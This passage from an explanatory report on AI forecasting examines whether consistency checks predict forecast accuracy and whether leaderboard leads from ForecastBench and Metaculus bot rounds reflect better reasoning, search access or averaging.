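| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Conditional probability had the highest correlation, 0.92, of the 40 that the researchers calculated using two measures of inconsistency and two sets of questions. With so few forecasters, some of the 40 were likely to be high by chance, so conditional probability may not be the most useful check. The negation results are another reason for caution, because on the news questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

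Consistency and accuracy are related overall partly because better models do better at most things. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test that involves no forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting accuracy on the same two sets. This measure of inconsistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did. A second measure of inconsistency had higher overall correlations with accuracy, 0.85 and 0.66.

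The researchers also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

Passing a check is therefore much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Someone who gives an outbreak a 40% chance and "no outbreak" a 60% chance is also consistent, but is badly wrong if the true chance is 10%.

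Consistency checks are most useful for questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks for events up to 2028. These can reveal mistakes now, but nobody can yet tell which of the consistent forecasts are accurate.

### Skill without better reasoning

Even a clear and lasting lead over other forecasters may not come from better reasoning. In the outbreak example, A could reduce expected squared error by four times A's lead over B just by reading one more document, the laboratory report, and taking a simple average. Real search tools can have a similar effect. In *WorldReasoner*, access to search raised accuracy by 10 points.

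Cassi's system on ForecastBench generates sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Its high rank shows that the whole system forecasts well, but any of these steps could be the reason.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He adds that the leaders are usually specialised systems built around language models, with general-purpose models about six months behind.

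Part of a lead may also come from averaging forecasts. In the spring Metaculus round, the top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, a difference small enough to be luck. Averaging has limits, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.

In the spring round, Metaculus came close to isolating the effect of reasoning by running eight models in two versions each, one of which reasoned more before answering. That version did better in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen 0.4% of the time.

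Averaging might explain the difference in ReC4TS, but it is unlikely to do so here, because Metaculus's bots normally combine five forecasts per question. But all eight pairs answered the same questions, so the same luck could have affected every pair. For example, if extra reasoning mainly made the models more cautious, a season with many surprises could have favoured the version with extra reasoning in all eight.
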